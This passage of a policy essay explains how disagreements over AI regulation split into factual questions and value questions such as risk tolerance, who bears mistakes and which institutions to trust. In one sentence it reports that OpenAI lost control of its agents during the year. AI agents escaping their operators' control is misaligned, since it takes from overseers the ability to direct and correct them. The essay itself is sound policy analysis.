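Other disagreements would remain even with perfect information, so more testing of AI models would not resolve them. Suppose two officials agree that a rule will cost $200 million a year and remove a 0.1 percent annual chance of a disaster that would do $100 billion of damage. On average, the rule prevents $100 million of damage a year, half of what it costs. One official rejects it for that reason. The other accepts it because a society may never recover from some disasters. People buy fire insurance for a similar reason, even though it costs more than the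 average loss.

They might also disagree about who should bear the risk of a mistake. People who think it is worse to endanger bystanders than to deny customers a benefit will accept stricter rules on the same evidence, while people who give more weight to the freedom to build and publish will want proof of harm first.

People also disagree about which institutions to trust. Some fear companies that answer mainly to their investors, and others fear officials who might use a safety law to punish a critic. Both groups had reason for concern during the year, when OpenAI lost control of its agents and a federal court found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic. Limits on official power, such as published criteria and a right of appeal, can reassure those who fear officials while keeping the law in place.

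These two kinds of disagreement are easy to confuse because people often defend a value by citing a fact. A lobbyist who cites compliance costs may oppose the rule even if complying cost nothing, and a campaigner who cites a dangerous test result may want the model stopped even if the next test finds nothing. An official can tell which kind of disagreement it is by asking each of them what result would change their mind. The official can commission a study if they name a result that can be measured, but if no result would change their mind, elected politicians should decide the matter openly.
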